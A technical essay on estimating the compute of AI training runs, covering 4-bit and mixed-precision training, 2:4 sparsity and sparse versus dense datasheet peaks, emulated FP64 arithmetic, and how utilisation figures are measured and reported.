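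Test scores make 4-bit training look better, but they are too noisy to reveal a loss gap of 1%. Nvidia's NVFP4 model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the FP8 model. It was slightly ahead in mathematics and about three points behind in coding. Agrusa and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, and its MMLU-Pro scores varied by almost 10% of their value. Nvidia's near-tie therefore rules out serious damage but does not show that r is close to 1.

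### What a "4-bit run" contains

All of these runs mix formats. Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model uses FP4 only for the inputs to matrix products in most of its linear layers. The linear layers in the first two and last eight of its 62 blocks, 16% of all its linear layers, stay in BF16. The table that turns tokens into numbers, the final output layer, attention and normalization also stay in BF16 or FP32. DeepSeek-V3 keeps these same parts in higher-precision formats, along with the gates that choose among its sub-networks.

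Nvidia's recipe uses FP32 to add up the products, accumulate the gradients (the computed directions of adjustment), and store a master copy of the weights. The master copy is in FP32 because a single adjustment is usually much smaller than the gap between neighboring FP4 values and would otherwise be lost in rounding.

The software rounds gradients to FP4 stochastically. A value of 2.4 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, so the software rounds it up 40% of the time and down 60% of the time, and the errors average out. For one of the three matrix products in each layer, it also mixes neighboring numbers before rounding with a random Hadamard transform, which spreads an outlier over several values and cancels out in the product. These steps add some operations that 6ND does not include.

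The longer formats are necessary. When every linear layer used FP4, Nvidia's training diverged, meaning the loss stopped falling and grew out of control. With Agrusa and colleagues' improved recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after 300 billion tokens when all layers used NVFP4. They kept the last 15% of the layers in BF16 for the full runs. The estimates of r above therefore apply to mixtures of formats, and a run made up entirely of 4-bit operations might not finish.

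The BF16 share also limits the speed, as in the Rubin example above. On a B200, a run with 16% of its operations in BF16 can be at most 2.7 times as fast as one entirely in BF16. The mixture is easy to miss in databases of models. Epoch AI, for example, lists mixed runs under the shorter format because most of their operations use it.

A developer can also change the mixture of formats during training. When Nvidia switched the forward pass of the 12-billion-parameter model to BF16 for the last 18% of the tokens, which affected only about 6% of all computations, the gap to FP8 fell from 1.5% to 0.5%. Switching both passes closed it completely. Most of the gap seems to come from the forward pass, and Kim, Saha and colleagues found the same in their 430-million-parameter model. Using NVFP4 only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94% to 1.22%, compared with 0.32% to 0.72% for the backward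 pass. Two developers could therefore both report "NVFP4 training" and have quite different exchange rates.

### Larger models, longer runs and reinforcement learning

The published 4-bit comparisons are small compared with the training runs of leading models. By the 6ND estimate, Nvidia's 10-trillion-token run took about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 2% of the total for Llama 3.1 405B. Agrusa and colleagues do not claim that their conclusions hold for larger production runs. They also found that the ranking of their recipes settled only well after 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first. This is a problem for any exchange rate derived from small experiments, including the scaling laws above.

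Low precision could also do more harm in very long training runs. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* predicts that, at low precision, a model of a given size eventually gets worse with more data. Nvidia trained its model on more than 800 tokens per parameter without any such reversal, so the turning point for NVFP4, if there is one, probably lies beyond that. Kumar and colleagues describe a related effect in models trained in BF16 and rounded afterwards. Rounding degrades a model more the longer it has been trained, and extra data can eventually make the rounded model worse.

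Evidence is most limited for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training adjusts its parameters to raise the answers' scores. These two steps often run on separate software and may use different number formats. If the model generates answers in FP4 and trains in BF16, the answers come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. The loss on ordinary text does not measure this mismatch, so exchange rates from pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, may not apply to reinforcement learning.

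*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics* reports that NVFP4 matched BF16 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in tests that included supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from example answers. Kim, Saha and colleagues also cite a 2026 recipe by Li and the company humans& for reinforcement learning in NVFP4. The recipe keeps the first and last blocks in a format with more bits. This suggests that 4-bit reinforcement learning is workable, but it does not give a value for r. Measuring r would require comparing complete runs that reach the same task performance, and counting the operations for generating answers separately from those for updating the model.

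## Sparse and emulated operations that are credited but not performed

Some datasheet peaks include operations that the chip skips. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations in the sparse peak. A 4-bit operation, by contrast, may do less for a model than a 16-bit one, but the chip does perform it.

In 2:4 structured sparsity, at most two of every four consecutive weights can be non-zero. If four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.7, and their inputs are 2, 3, 1 and 4, the exact sum of the products is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 2.8 = −1.1.

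1. The developer sets the two smallest weights to zero, which leaves 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7.
2. The software stores only 0.9 and −0.7, each with a 2-bit index that records its position.
3. The chip uses the indices to pick out the first and fourth inputs and computes 0.9 × 2 − 0.7 × 4 = −1.0.

The chip has performed two multiplications and two additions, or four operations. The full calculation would take eight, and the sparse peak counts all eight. The chip can finish the group in half the time, so the rate on the datasheet doubles, but the chip performs no more operations per second than before.

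The result also changed from −1.1 to −1.0, so sparsity is an approximation. Half the weights become zero, but memory use falls by less than half. With 16-bit weights, the group shrinks from 64 bits to 36, or 9 bits per weight, which is more than FP8 needs. Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, adds that only one of the two matrices in a product can be sparse.

### Two meanings of 1,979

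The H100's dense BF16 peak is 989 trillion operations per second. Its sparse BF16 peak and dense FP8 peak are both about 1,979 trillion. An analyst who mistakes either of these for the dense BF16 peak will get a plausible compute estimate that is twice as high as it should be. For Llama 3.1 405B, the hardware formula with 40% utilisation would give 7.6 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Checking utilization against typical values may not catch the error. Meta's sustained rate of about 400 trillion operations per second is 40% of the dense peak and 20% of the sparse peak, and both percentages fall within the 20% to 60% range that Erben and colleagues give as typical for language models. The figures of 624 trillion for the A100 and 4,500 trillion for the B200 are ambiguous in the same way.

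Specialists can make this mistake too. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AMD, gives the B300's FP8 peak as 10,000 trillion operations per second. The dense peak is 4,500 trillion, so the paper's figure is probably a sparse one.

The H100's specified peak is 1,979 teraFLOP/s for both sparse 16-bit and dense FP8 arithmetic, but their speeds differ in practice. Qin timed the matrix products of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 and found that sparse 16-bit arithmetic reached only 74% of the speed of dense FP8. Adding sparsity to FP8 made the products 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on the chip, and 1.42 times as fast on the H100. Because sparsity skips half of the credited operations, the H100 then performed only about 71% as many operations per second as in dense FP8.

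### Quality with half the weights removed

If four weights follow a normal distribution, removing the two smallest in magnitude discards about 13% of the sum of their squares on average. Storing the other two more precisely does not recover this loss. Qin calculates a relative error of about 36% for 2:4 sparsity on such data, compared with 12% for dense 4-bit integers and 0.6% for 8-bit ones. In Qin's tests, when the chip supported a shorter dense format, switching to it was faster and more accurate than adding sparsity.

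Pruned models need retraining to recover lost accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B in FP8 solved 55% of a sample of school mathematics problems, but only 3% after pruning without retraining. Sparse-Llama, a version retrained on 13 billion tokens, solved 63%, and the H100 processed prompts 27% faster with it than with the dense FP8 model. Qin's own version, retrained on 1 billion tokens, predicted text almost as well as Sparse-Llama but solved only 31%. Measures based on text prediction can therefore make a sparse model look better than it is.

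Milder sparsity patterns hurt model quality less. *SlideSparse* (2026) keeps six of every eight weights and rearranges them so that existing 2:4 hardware can process them. Without retraining, a Qwen3 model pruned this way scored 51.6% on average, compared with 54.0% for the dense model. Demand for 2:4 itself seems low. Qin reports that the maintainers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, removed 2:4 support in 2026 because few people relied on it.

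Evidence on pretraining comes from much smaller models than the leading ones. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (Madhyastha, Haziza et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, describes training models of 1 and 7 billion parameters with sparse arithmetic in the feed-forward layers, then switching to dense arithmetic for the rest of the run. The final losses were about the same as with dense training (1.866 against 1.863 for the larger model). When the smaller model's feed-forward weights stayed sparse throughout, its loss was about 3% higher.

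The larger model needed dense arithmetic for 38,000 of its 48,000 steps, and the smaller one needed it for half of its steps. The paper reports a 1.39 times speedup for the larger model, but even if the sparse steps took no time, a dense run of the same length could take at most 1.26 times as long. There seems to be no published example of a leading model pretrained with 2:4 sparsity, so the dense peak is the sensible default for estimating training compute.

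### How to count skipped operations

Erben and colleagues count only operations that involve active or non-zero parameters, both for 2:4 sparsity and for mixture-of-experts models. For mixture-of-experts models, 6ND already does this. The hardware formula also needs no change, because sub-networks that a token does not use take up no chip time, and nobody credits the chip with the work it would have done in them.

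With 2:4 sparsity, the two formulas can give different totals. In the formula that uses N, halving N halves the total, as the principle requires. For the hardware formula, Erben and colleagues advise substituting "the according peak FLOP performance", but their annex recommends adjusting the utilisation rate instead. If an analyst substitutes the sparse peak and measures utilisation against it, the total includes the skipped operations and has to be halved to agree with the principle.

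Halving N can also undercount the operations performed. Only two of the three matrix products behind 6ND take the weights as input, so sparse weights can reduce each of those from 2 operations per parameter per token to 1. The third, which computes the weight gradients, still takes 2. The chip therefore performs at least 4 operations per parameter per token, whereas 6ND with half the parameters gives 3. A precise rule would have to state which of these products count.

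### Rubin's inference and training peaks

Nvidia's specifications for Rubin distinguish sparse from dense peaks mainly through labels and footnotes. Nvidia lists 50,000 trillion FP4 operations per second for "inference", which a footnote identifies as sparse, and 35,000 trillion for "training", which is dense. The sparse peak is only 1.43 times the dense one, so halving it, as analysts can do for older chips, would give 25,000 trillion and understate the dense peak by 29%.

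The labels also affect comparisons between generations. When Nvidia launched Rubin, Tom's Hardware reported that it had 5 times the inference rate and 3.5 times the training rate of the Blackwell GB200. Both ratios imply a GB200 rate of 10,000 trillion operations per second, close to the B200's dense peak of 9,000 trillion. The fivefold figure therefore seems to compare a sparse peak with a dense one. Rubin's dense FP4 peak is 2.6 times the 13,500 trillion of the B300, which is from the Blackwell Ultra generation.

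Rubin's sparse peak relies on a different kind of sparsity from Blackwell's. For FP4, Blackwell keeps or drops weights in adjacent pairs, keeping two of every four pairs. Qin found that this discards about one and a half times as much as ordinary 2:4 sparsity. After retraining on a billion tokens, the sparse model solved 13% of the mathematics problems, compared with 46% for the dense FP4 model.

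Rubin uses 2:4 sparsity again and can create the zeros while the model runs. Nvidia says the chip calculates attention scores in full, then compresses them into 2:4 form. The next two steps, which normalize the scores and multiply them by another matrix, process only the remaining values. According to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the method also skips near-zero values in other layers. Users turn it on with a setting, and Nvidia claims most models need no retraining.

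Nvidia's benchmarks show sparse results close to dense ones. Qin's tests on older chips support this better for attention than for other layers. Keeping the two largest of every four attention scores lowered mathematics results by 1 to 3 points relative to NVFP4. Applying 2:4 sparsity to the inputs of the linear layers in Qwen3-8B lowered them by 26 points relative to MXFP4. Rubin's method may select values better, but independent tests are needed to show this. In any case, the peak of 50,000 trillion is a poor basis for estimating training compute, because Nvidia gives the dense figure for training.

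### Emulated 64-bit arithmetic

Emulation creates the opposite problem: the chip performs many more operations than the datasheet counts. Scientific simulations often need FP64, or double precision, which has a 53-bit significand. AI does not need fast FP64 circuits, and they take up chip area. Rubin's native FP64 peak is 33 trillion operations per second, about the same as the 33.5 trillion that The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* gives for the H100's general-purpose units. The H100's tensor cores are twice as fast at FP64.

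The Ozaki scheme uses low-precision tensor cores to fill this gap. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) describes the original version, which splits each matrix into slices, multiplies the slices without rounding errors and adds up the results. The same idea works with decimal numbers. A calculator that can multiply only two-digit numbers can still find 1,234 × 5,678:

12 × 56 × 10,000 + (12 × 78 + 34 × 56) × 100 + 34 × 78 = 7,006,652

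If each of two numbers is split into two parts, multiplying them takes four small multiplications instead of one large one. Świrydowicz and colleagues say FP64 accuracy requires seven or eight INT8 slices per matrix, which means up to 64 matrix products, although software can skip some that barely affect the result.

A newer version, Ozaki II, needs fewer products because it works with remainders. To multiply 17 by 23, it could divide both numbers by 7, 8 and 9. The remainders are 3, 1 and 8 for 17, and 2, 7 and 5 for 23. Multiplying the matching remainders and dividing again leaves 6, 7 and 4. The correct answer, 391, is the only whole number below 7 × 8 × 9 = 504 with these remainders. For FP64 accuracy, Ozaki II needs about 16 divisors and one INT8 matrix product for each.

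Nvidia gives Rubin a peak rate of 200 trillion FP64 operations per second for matrix multiplication, but explains in a footnote that this uses emulation on tensor cores. The native rate is one-sixth of that. Rubin's INT8 peak of 250 trillion operations per second is far too low to support the emulated rate, so the emulation presumably uses FP8. At its FP8 peak, the chip could perform about 87 FP8 operations in the time of each credited FP64 operation. However, Nvidia (2026) advertised its scientific systems by their native rate, 5,000 trillion FP64 operations per second for up to 144 chips.

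Świrydowicz and colleagues measured how much emulation helps. Their results, abridged here, are in trillions of credited FP64 operations per second for square matrices of two sizes. The GB300 contains a version of the B300 chip.

| Chip and method | Native, size 1,024 | Emulated, size 1,024 | Native, size 32,768 | Emulated, size 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X, INT8 | 38.3 | 6.7 | 66.3 | 134.4 |
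| Nvidia B200, INT8 | 27.1 | 7.7 | 36.1 | 126.6 |
| Nvidia GB300, INT8 | 1.05 | 3.2 | 1.10 | 9.1 |
| Nvidia GB300, FP8 | 1.05 | 4.6 | 1.10 | 74.2 |

On large matrices, the B200 was 3.5 times as fast with emulation as with native FP64 arithmetic. It had to perform about 2,000 trillion INT8 operations per second to be credited with 127 trillion FP64 operations per second. On small matrices, emulation was slower than native arithmetic on both the B200 and the MI355X. The GB300's speedups are large mostly because its native FP64 rate is very low.

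The AMD researchers also object that emulation roughly triples the memory needed for a large matrix product, from 37.5 to about 120 gigabytes in one case. They add that it works only for matrix multiplication, while ten of the eleven scientific applications and benchmarks they examined depend mainly on other operations.

Their third objection is that emulation can be inaccurate for some inputs. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which should leave the product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer every time, but the emulated results became less accurate as the range of powers grew, and eventually badly wrong. They also cite *Analysis of Floating-Point Matrix Multiplication Computed via Integer Arithmetic* (2025), which independently found problems with poorly scaled inputs.

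Nvidia's Dan Ernst defends the method in comments reported by TechBriefly (2026): "it's still FP64. It's not mixed precision." Nvidia's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* gives a more detailed reply. The software examines the inputs, chooses enough bits to match native accuracy, and switches to native arithmetic when emulation would not help. In Quantum Espresso, a materials science program, this made a whole calculation 1.5 times as fast.

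The AMD accuracy test used software from the Japanese research institute RIKEN, so it does not show that Nvidia's safeguards fail. In AMD's tests, Ozaki II also gave identical results on all three chips, while native FP64 did not. But Nvidia's safeguards make the speed depend on the data. If the software switches to native arithmetic, a Rubin chip can reach only 33 trillion operations per second instead of 200 trillion.

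AMD has a commercial interest in native FP64 and projects more than 200 trillion native operations per second for its MI430X, due in 2027 (AMD, 2026). Buyers may therefore see about 200 trillion on the specifications of both the MI430X and Rubin, although Rubin can approach that rate only in suitable matrix products. AMD's AI chip, the MI455X, has a native FP64 peak of 5 trillion. Świrydowicz and colleagues conclude that neither the MI455X nor Rubin can replace a chip designed for scientific computing.

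## From the datasheet peak to the rate a training run sustains

Even the dense peak for the right format is a theoretical rate. It equals the number of operations a chip's circuits can perform per clock cycle multiplied by the highest clock speed, and it assumes that every multiplier has numbers to work on in every cycle. Meta's H100s sustained about 40% of their BF16 peak while training Llama 3.1 405B. Some of the losses occur inside each chip, and others arise because thousands of chips have to work together.

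### Losses inside one chip

High clock speeds take a lot of power, and a chip that reaches its power limit has to slow down. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Datacenter TCO for LLM Inference with FP8*, timed FP8 multiplications of square matrices on an H100 with a 700-watt limit. On matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the chip drew 690 watts but reached only 59% of its FP8 peak, so power was probably the main constraint. Intel's Gaudi 2 reached 94% of its much lower peak while staying below its power limit. Heat has a smaller effect. Llama's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes to midday temperatures affecting the chips' clock speeds.

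Other workloads never reach the power limit because something else limits the chip's speed first. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compares Nvidia's B200 and B300 on four models. The more of its 1,100-watt limit the B300 used, the better it did relative to the B200.

Chips reach a much smaller share of their peak rate when multiplying small matrices than large ones. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the H100 reached only 11% of its FP8 peak. The multiplication would take about 1 microsecond at the peak rate but took about 10, probably because most of the time went to starting the calculation and spreading it across the chip. The Gaudi 2 has less than half the H100's peak, but Kim and colleagues found it 1.7 times as fast at this size.

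Differences in efficiency can reverse the ranking of two chips. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) tested chips on matrix shapes that Meta had used to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In BF16, the H100 and H200 reached about 720 trillion operations per second, or 73% of their peak. AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion, or 47% of its peak of 1,307 trillion. The MI300X's peak is 32% higher than the H100's, but it was 14% slower in this test. In FP8, the Nvidia chips reached about 1,280 trillion, or 65% of their peak, and the MI300X about 990 trillion.

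These results are from December 2024 and reflect AMD's software at the time as much as its hardware. The MI300X needed a custom software build from an AMD engineer to perform this well. The test method also matters. Patel and colleagues criticize a popular benchmark, which showed the two chips nearly level, for reporting the fastest repetition instead of the median and for not clearing the chip's cache, a small and fast internal memory, between repetitions.

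Memory bandwidth becomes the limit when a calculation does little work on each number it reads. The roofline model expresses this as

attainable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

The H100 has a peak of 989 trillion BF16 operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second, a ratio of 295 operations per byte. A calculation that performs fewer than 295 operations for each byte it moves to or from memory therefore cannot reach the peak.

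1. Multiplying two square matrices of size n takes 2n³ operations. The chip reads two matrices and writes one. In BF16, with two bytes per number, it moves 6n² bytes.
2. The product therefore has 2n³/6n² = n/3 operations per byte.
3. For n = 4,096, this is 1,365, and memory is not the limit. For n = 512, it is 171, and the rate cannot exceed about 570 trillion operations per second, or 58% of the peak.
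4. Adding two matrices takes only one operation for every 6 bytes. The rate cannot exceed 0.56 trillion operations per second, less than 0.1% of the peak.

Training involves many calculations like the one in step 4. For example, each layer of Llama 3.1 405B adds its results to its inputs. For a text of 8,192 tokens, one addition would take an H100 about 0.24 milliseconds. Multiplying the same inputs by a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix would take about 4.4 milliseconds at the peak rate. The multiplication requires 33,000 times as many operations but takes only 18 times as long.

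Generating text is also limited by memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calculates that a model writing one token at a time for a single user performs about one operation per byte, which limits an H100 to 0.3% of its BF16 peak. Handling many requests at once raises this figure. The limit matters for reinforcement learning, where much of the work is generating answers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 chips, with 3.9 to 5.4 chips generating answers for each chip that updated the model.

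### Losses between chips

Large models do not fit on one chip, so they are split across many chips that have to exchange parameters, activations and gradients. The chips lose less time if they do this while calculating. In *MegaScale* (2024), overlapping communication with computation raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) by 6.2 percentage points for a 175-billion-parameter model on 256 chips.

Mixture-of-experts models require chips to exchange even more data, because each token must travel to the chips that hold its sub-networks and back. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from Nvidia, estimates that this communication can take up to 60% of DeepSeek-V3's training time if developers do not optimize it. Faster links help a lot. Nvidia's *Performance*, a page of benchmark results for the company's training software, lists 732 trillion operations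 per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on B200s in eight-chip servers. GB200s, which are from the same generation but have fast links between 72 chips, reached 1,090 trillion. The GB200's peak is only about 11% higher than the B200's, so most of the 49% difference probably comes from the links.

Communication also competes with arithmetic for parts of the chip. Reflection found that a normalization routine took up so many of the chip's processors that communication stalled. Replacing the routine shortened each training step by 10%.

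Chips can also be idle while they wait for their turn. In pipeline parallelism, each group of chips holds one stage of the model, a set of consecutive layers, and small batches of text (micro-batches) pass through the stages in order. The last stage has nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches it. With p stages and m micro-batches, the chips are idle for this share of the time:

(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

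For *GLM-130B* (2022), with 8 stages and 176 micro-batches, this gives 3.8% idle time. Llama 3.1 405B had 16 stages, but on 16,384 chips each pipeline received only 16 texts per training step. If each text was one micro-batch, the chips would have been idle 48% of the time.

Meta reduced this idle time by giving each chip several separate slices of the model, so that later chips could start sooner. With V slices per chip, the idle time is (p − 1)/(V × m) of the working time. Eight slices of about one layer each would reduce it to 12%. On 8,192 chips, each pipeline received 32 texts, which would halve the idle time to 6%. The increase from 6% to 12% would by itself lower MFU from 43% to about 41%, the same drop that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports between the two cluster sizes.

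Larger batches reduce idle time too. *MegaScale* gained 3.0 points of MFU by tripling the batch size, but very large batches can make a model learn less from each token. *PipeFill* (2024) estimates that scaling a run to 8,000 chips can increase idle time enough to lower utilisation by more than 60%.

### Failures and restarts

MFU figures usually describe steps that run normally, but large training runs stop often. Llama's training had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every 2.8 hours, although Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

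*Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection trained Beam, a mixture-of-experts model with 23.4 billion active parameters, on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days. MFU was 21% in steady operation. After each restart, the chips took a median of 34 minutes to return to 90% of their usual speed, which lowered the average MFU to 18%. Goodput, the share of elapsed time spent on steps that contributed to the final model, was 77%. The remaining time included 103 recoveries, repeated work and 1.7 days when the cluster did other jobs. Reflection later fixed many of the problems, and goodput rose to 92% for the last fifth of the steps.

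Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of the peak over the whole period. The 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for Beam's 23.8 trillion training tokens, which is 13% of the 2.6 × 10²⁵ that the chips could have performed at their peak. An analyst who starts from the 21.9 days should therefore use 13% or 14%, because 21% would overstate the total by half. Reflection also used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the run, so counting installed chips would add another 12.5% to the estimate.

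### Model and hardware utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) includes only the operations the model nominally requires, while hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) includes all the operations the chips execute, so recomputing activations raises only HFU. PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, was trained at an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8%. The chips therefore executed about 25% more operations than the model required, equivalent to three quarters of a forward pass.

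A high HFU can include wasted work. Korthikanti and colleagues measured 71.5 seconds per step, an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0% for a trillion-parameter model with little recomputation. With full recomputation, each step took 94.4 seconds. MFU would be about 43%, but HFU would still be about 57%, because the chips were just as busy. MFU is therefore the better guide to how fast training progresses.

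MFU still depends on how the developer counts nominal operations. Reflection's count leaves out attention, which would add only about 2% to Beam's pretraining total. When Reflection later trained Beam on texts of 512,000 tokens, the reported MFU was 7.7%. Attention accounts for a much larger share of the operations at that length, so this figure understates how much work the chips did.

### Reported rates and the choice of denominator

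The choice of denominator can change the percentage even more. An H100 that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second runs at 40% of its dense BF16 peak, 20% of its dense FP8 peak and 10% of its sparse FP8 peak.

There is no standard choice of peak for calculating MFU. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. *LLMQ* (2025), which covers training on consumer chips, adjusts MFU for the mix of formats in a run. The table below compares the BF16 peak with the peak of each run's main format. The first and last rows are real training runs by Meta and Reflection. The others are Nvidia benchmarks from its Megatron Core report, its *Performance* page, a newer version of that page and its archive of earlier *Performance* results.

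| Model and chip | Format | Trillion useful operations per second per chip | Share of dense BF16 peak | Share of dense peak in the main format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, H100 (Meta) | BF16 | 400 | 40% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, H100 | FP8 | 784 | 79% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 | FP8 | 2,126 | 94% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 | NVFP4 | 2,866 | 127% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | FP8 | 2,615 | 116% | 58% |
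| Llama 3.1 405B, GB300 | NVFP4 | 3,594 | 160% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | BF16 | 857 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB200 | MXFP8 | 1,048 | 47% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3, GB300 | MXFP8 | 1,635 | 73% | 36% |
| Beam, GB300 (Reflection, steady) | BF16 | 473 | 21% | 21% |

The percentages use the B200 and B300 peaks, as Reflection does for Beam. Nvidia rates the GB200 and GB300 about 11% higher, and using those ratings would lower the Blackwell percentages by about a tenth. Values in the BF16 column can exceed 100% because FP8 and FP4 have higher peaks than BF16. That column is useful for comparing speeds on the same chip, while the last column shows how much of the available hardware the run used.

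Nvidia's figures are probably higher than most developers achieve. The company tuned the settings for each benchmark, used at most 1,024 chips and distributed tokens evenly among the sub-networks, which does not happen automatically in real training. In an older Nvidia benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 reached 961 trillion operations per second in BF16 on the GB300, or 43% of the peak. Beam's 21% is about half of that, although the two models differ, and is below the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives as typical of large training runs.

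### Why utilisation falls as formats get shorter

A shorter format speeds up matrix multiplication but not the rest of a training step. According to Nvidia's Megatron Core report, matrix multiplication takes about 70% of the time for Llama 3.1 405B. If that part becomes twice as fast:

1. The matrix work shrinks from 70% of the original step time to 35%, and the other 30% stays the same.
2. The new step takes 65% of the original time, so it is 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as fast.
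3. The peak has doubled, so utilisation is 1.54/2 ≈ 77% of its former value. A run at 40% of the BF16 peak would be at 31% of the FP8 peak.

If matrix work takes a share f of the step's time and becomes s times as fast, the step becomes 1/(1 − f + f/s) times as fast. The table shows the results for f = 70% and f = 50%. DeepSeek-V3's matrix work takes slightly less than 50% of the step's time.

| Speedup of matrix work | Speedup of the step, f = 70% | Utilisation relative to before | Speedup of the step, f = 50% | Utilisation relative to before |
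|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.54 | 77% | 1.33 | 67% |
| 4 times | 2.11 | 53% | 1.60 | 40% |
| 6 times | 2.40 | 40% | 1.71 | 29% |

The last row corresponds to moving from BF16 to FP4 on a B300. Even if matrix work took no time, the step would be only 3.3 times as fast with f = 70% and twice as fast with f = 50%.

Measured speedups are often close to these values or below them. *LLMQ* reports that FP8 made training about 1.5 times as fast as BF16 for large enough models. DeepSeek-V3 gained only 22% on the GB200. Speedups fall short partly because matrix products do not always run twice as fast in FP8. Patel and colleagues found that FP8 products on the H100 were 1.78 times as fast as BF16 ones.

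Faster arithmetic also makes other delays a larger share of training time. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that in FP8 training on the GB200, the main bottleneck became the CPU, which sends instructions to the GPU. Nvidia's *Performance Tuning Guide* lists this as a common reason for disappointing FP8 speedups, along with running too little of the training step in FP8. Converting numbers to a shorter format also takes time. When converting to NVFP4, Nvidia's software computes the random Hadamard transform twice because this is faster than writing the result to memory and reading it back.

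FP4 has brought even smaller gains relative to the increase in peak. For Llama 3.1 405B on the GB300, NVFP4 was 1.37 times as fast as FP8, although the FP4 peak is three times the FP8 peak. For Nemotron 3 Super, one of its own mixture-of-experts models, Nvidia reports 831 trillion operations per second in MXFP8 and 864 trillion in NVFP4 on the same chip. Utilisation fell from 18% of the FP8 peak to 6% of the FP4 peak, even though training became 4% faster.

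Some of this decline may be temporary. On the GB300, Nvidia raised DeepSeek-V3's MXFP8 rate from 1,199 trillion operations per second in version 26.02 of its software to 1,635 trillion in version 26.08, a 36% gain. On the older H100, Nvidia's FP8 benchmark for Llama 3.1 405B already reaches 40% of the FP8 peak, about the same percentage as Meta's original run reached in BF16.

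## Estimating the compute of an undisclosed training run

The hardware formula needs a chip count, a running time, a peak rate and a utilisation figure. Meta and Reflection published enough to fill in all four for Llama 3.1 405B and Beam, but most leading developers do not publish this much. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that half of the models are missing from Our World in Data's chart of training compute because researchers could not produce an estimate. The missing models include almost every leading model of the past year. Most of the figures on the chart are Epoch AI's estimates, which Ritchie says can be off by as much as a factor of 30.

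### Filling in the missing inputs

Epoch AI prefers to count operations from a model's structure and training data, because the hardware formula usually requires guessing utilisation. When a developer keeps the model's size or data secret, analysts have to work from the hardware. Epoch AI's documentation suggests a substitute for each missing input.

| Missing input | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Chip time | Public information about the run, or the chip time of similar runs |
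| Chip type | A guess from the developer and the year (Google, for example, would have used its own TPUs) |
| Number format | A guess from the date and the developer, such as FP32 before 2019 |
| Utilisation | The rate of comparable models from the same period, typically 30% to 50% for large runs |

Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI reported that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 is an Nvidia chip from 2017.

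1. 2,500 chip-days are 2.16 × 10⁸ chip-seconds.
2. OpenAI did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumes FP16, because a major company was training the model in 2020. The V100's tensor cores have an FP16 peak of 125 trillion operations per second.
3. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation, which gives a total of 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

Only the chip time comes from OpenAI; the number format and utilisation are guesses. Raising utilisation to 50% would increase the total to 1.35 × 10²². Assuming FP32 instead of FP16 would reduce it to about 1.0 × 10²¹, because the V100's FP32 peak is about 15.7 trillion operations per second. The choice of format therefore affects this estimate far more than the choice of utilisation.

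An older guide from Epoch AI recommends assuming that companies train large models in the fastest available format, because they have engineers to optimise the training. The guide treats smaller academic projects differently, quoting a typical answer from PhD students: "I press the train button and wait." The rule worked well when the choice was mainly between FP32 and 16-bit formats. On a B300, however, the fastest format is FP4, with six times the BF16 peak, and few developers are known to have trained large models in it.

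If the chip type is unknown, the older guide uses the average peak of the hardware in that year's papers. For 2020, its 16-bit average is 420 trillion operations per second, higher than an A100's 312 trillion. The figure probably reflects Google's TPU v3, which Google rated at 420 trillion for a board of four chips. Applying this average to each chip in a V100 run would overestimate the total by a factor of 3.4.

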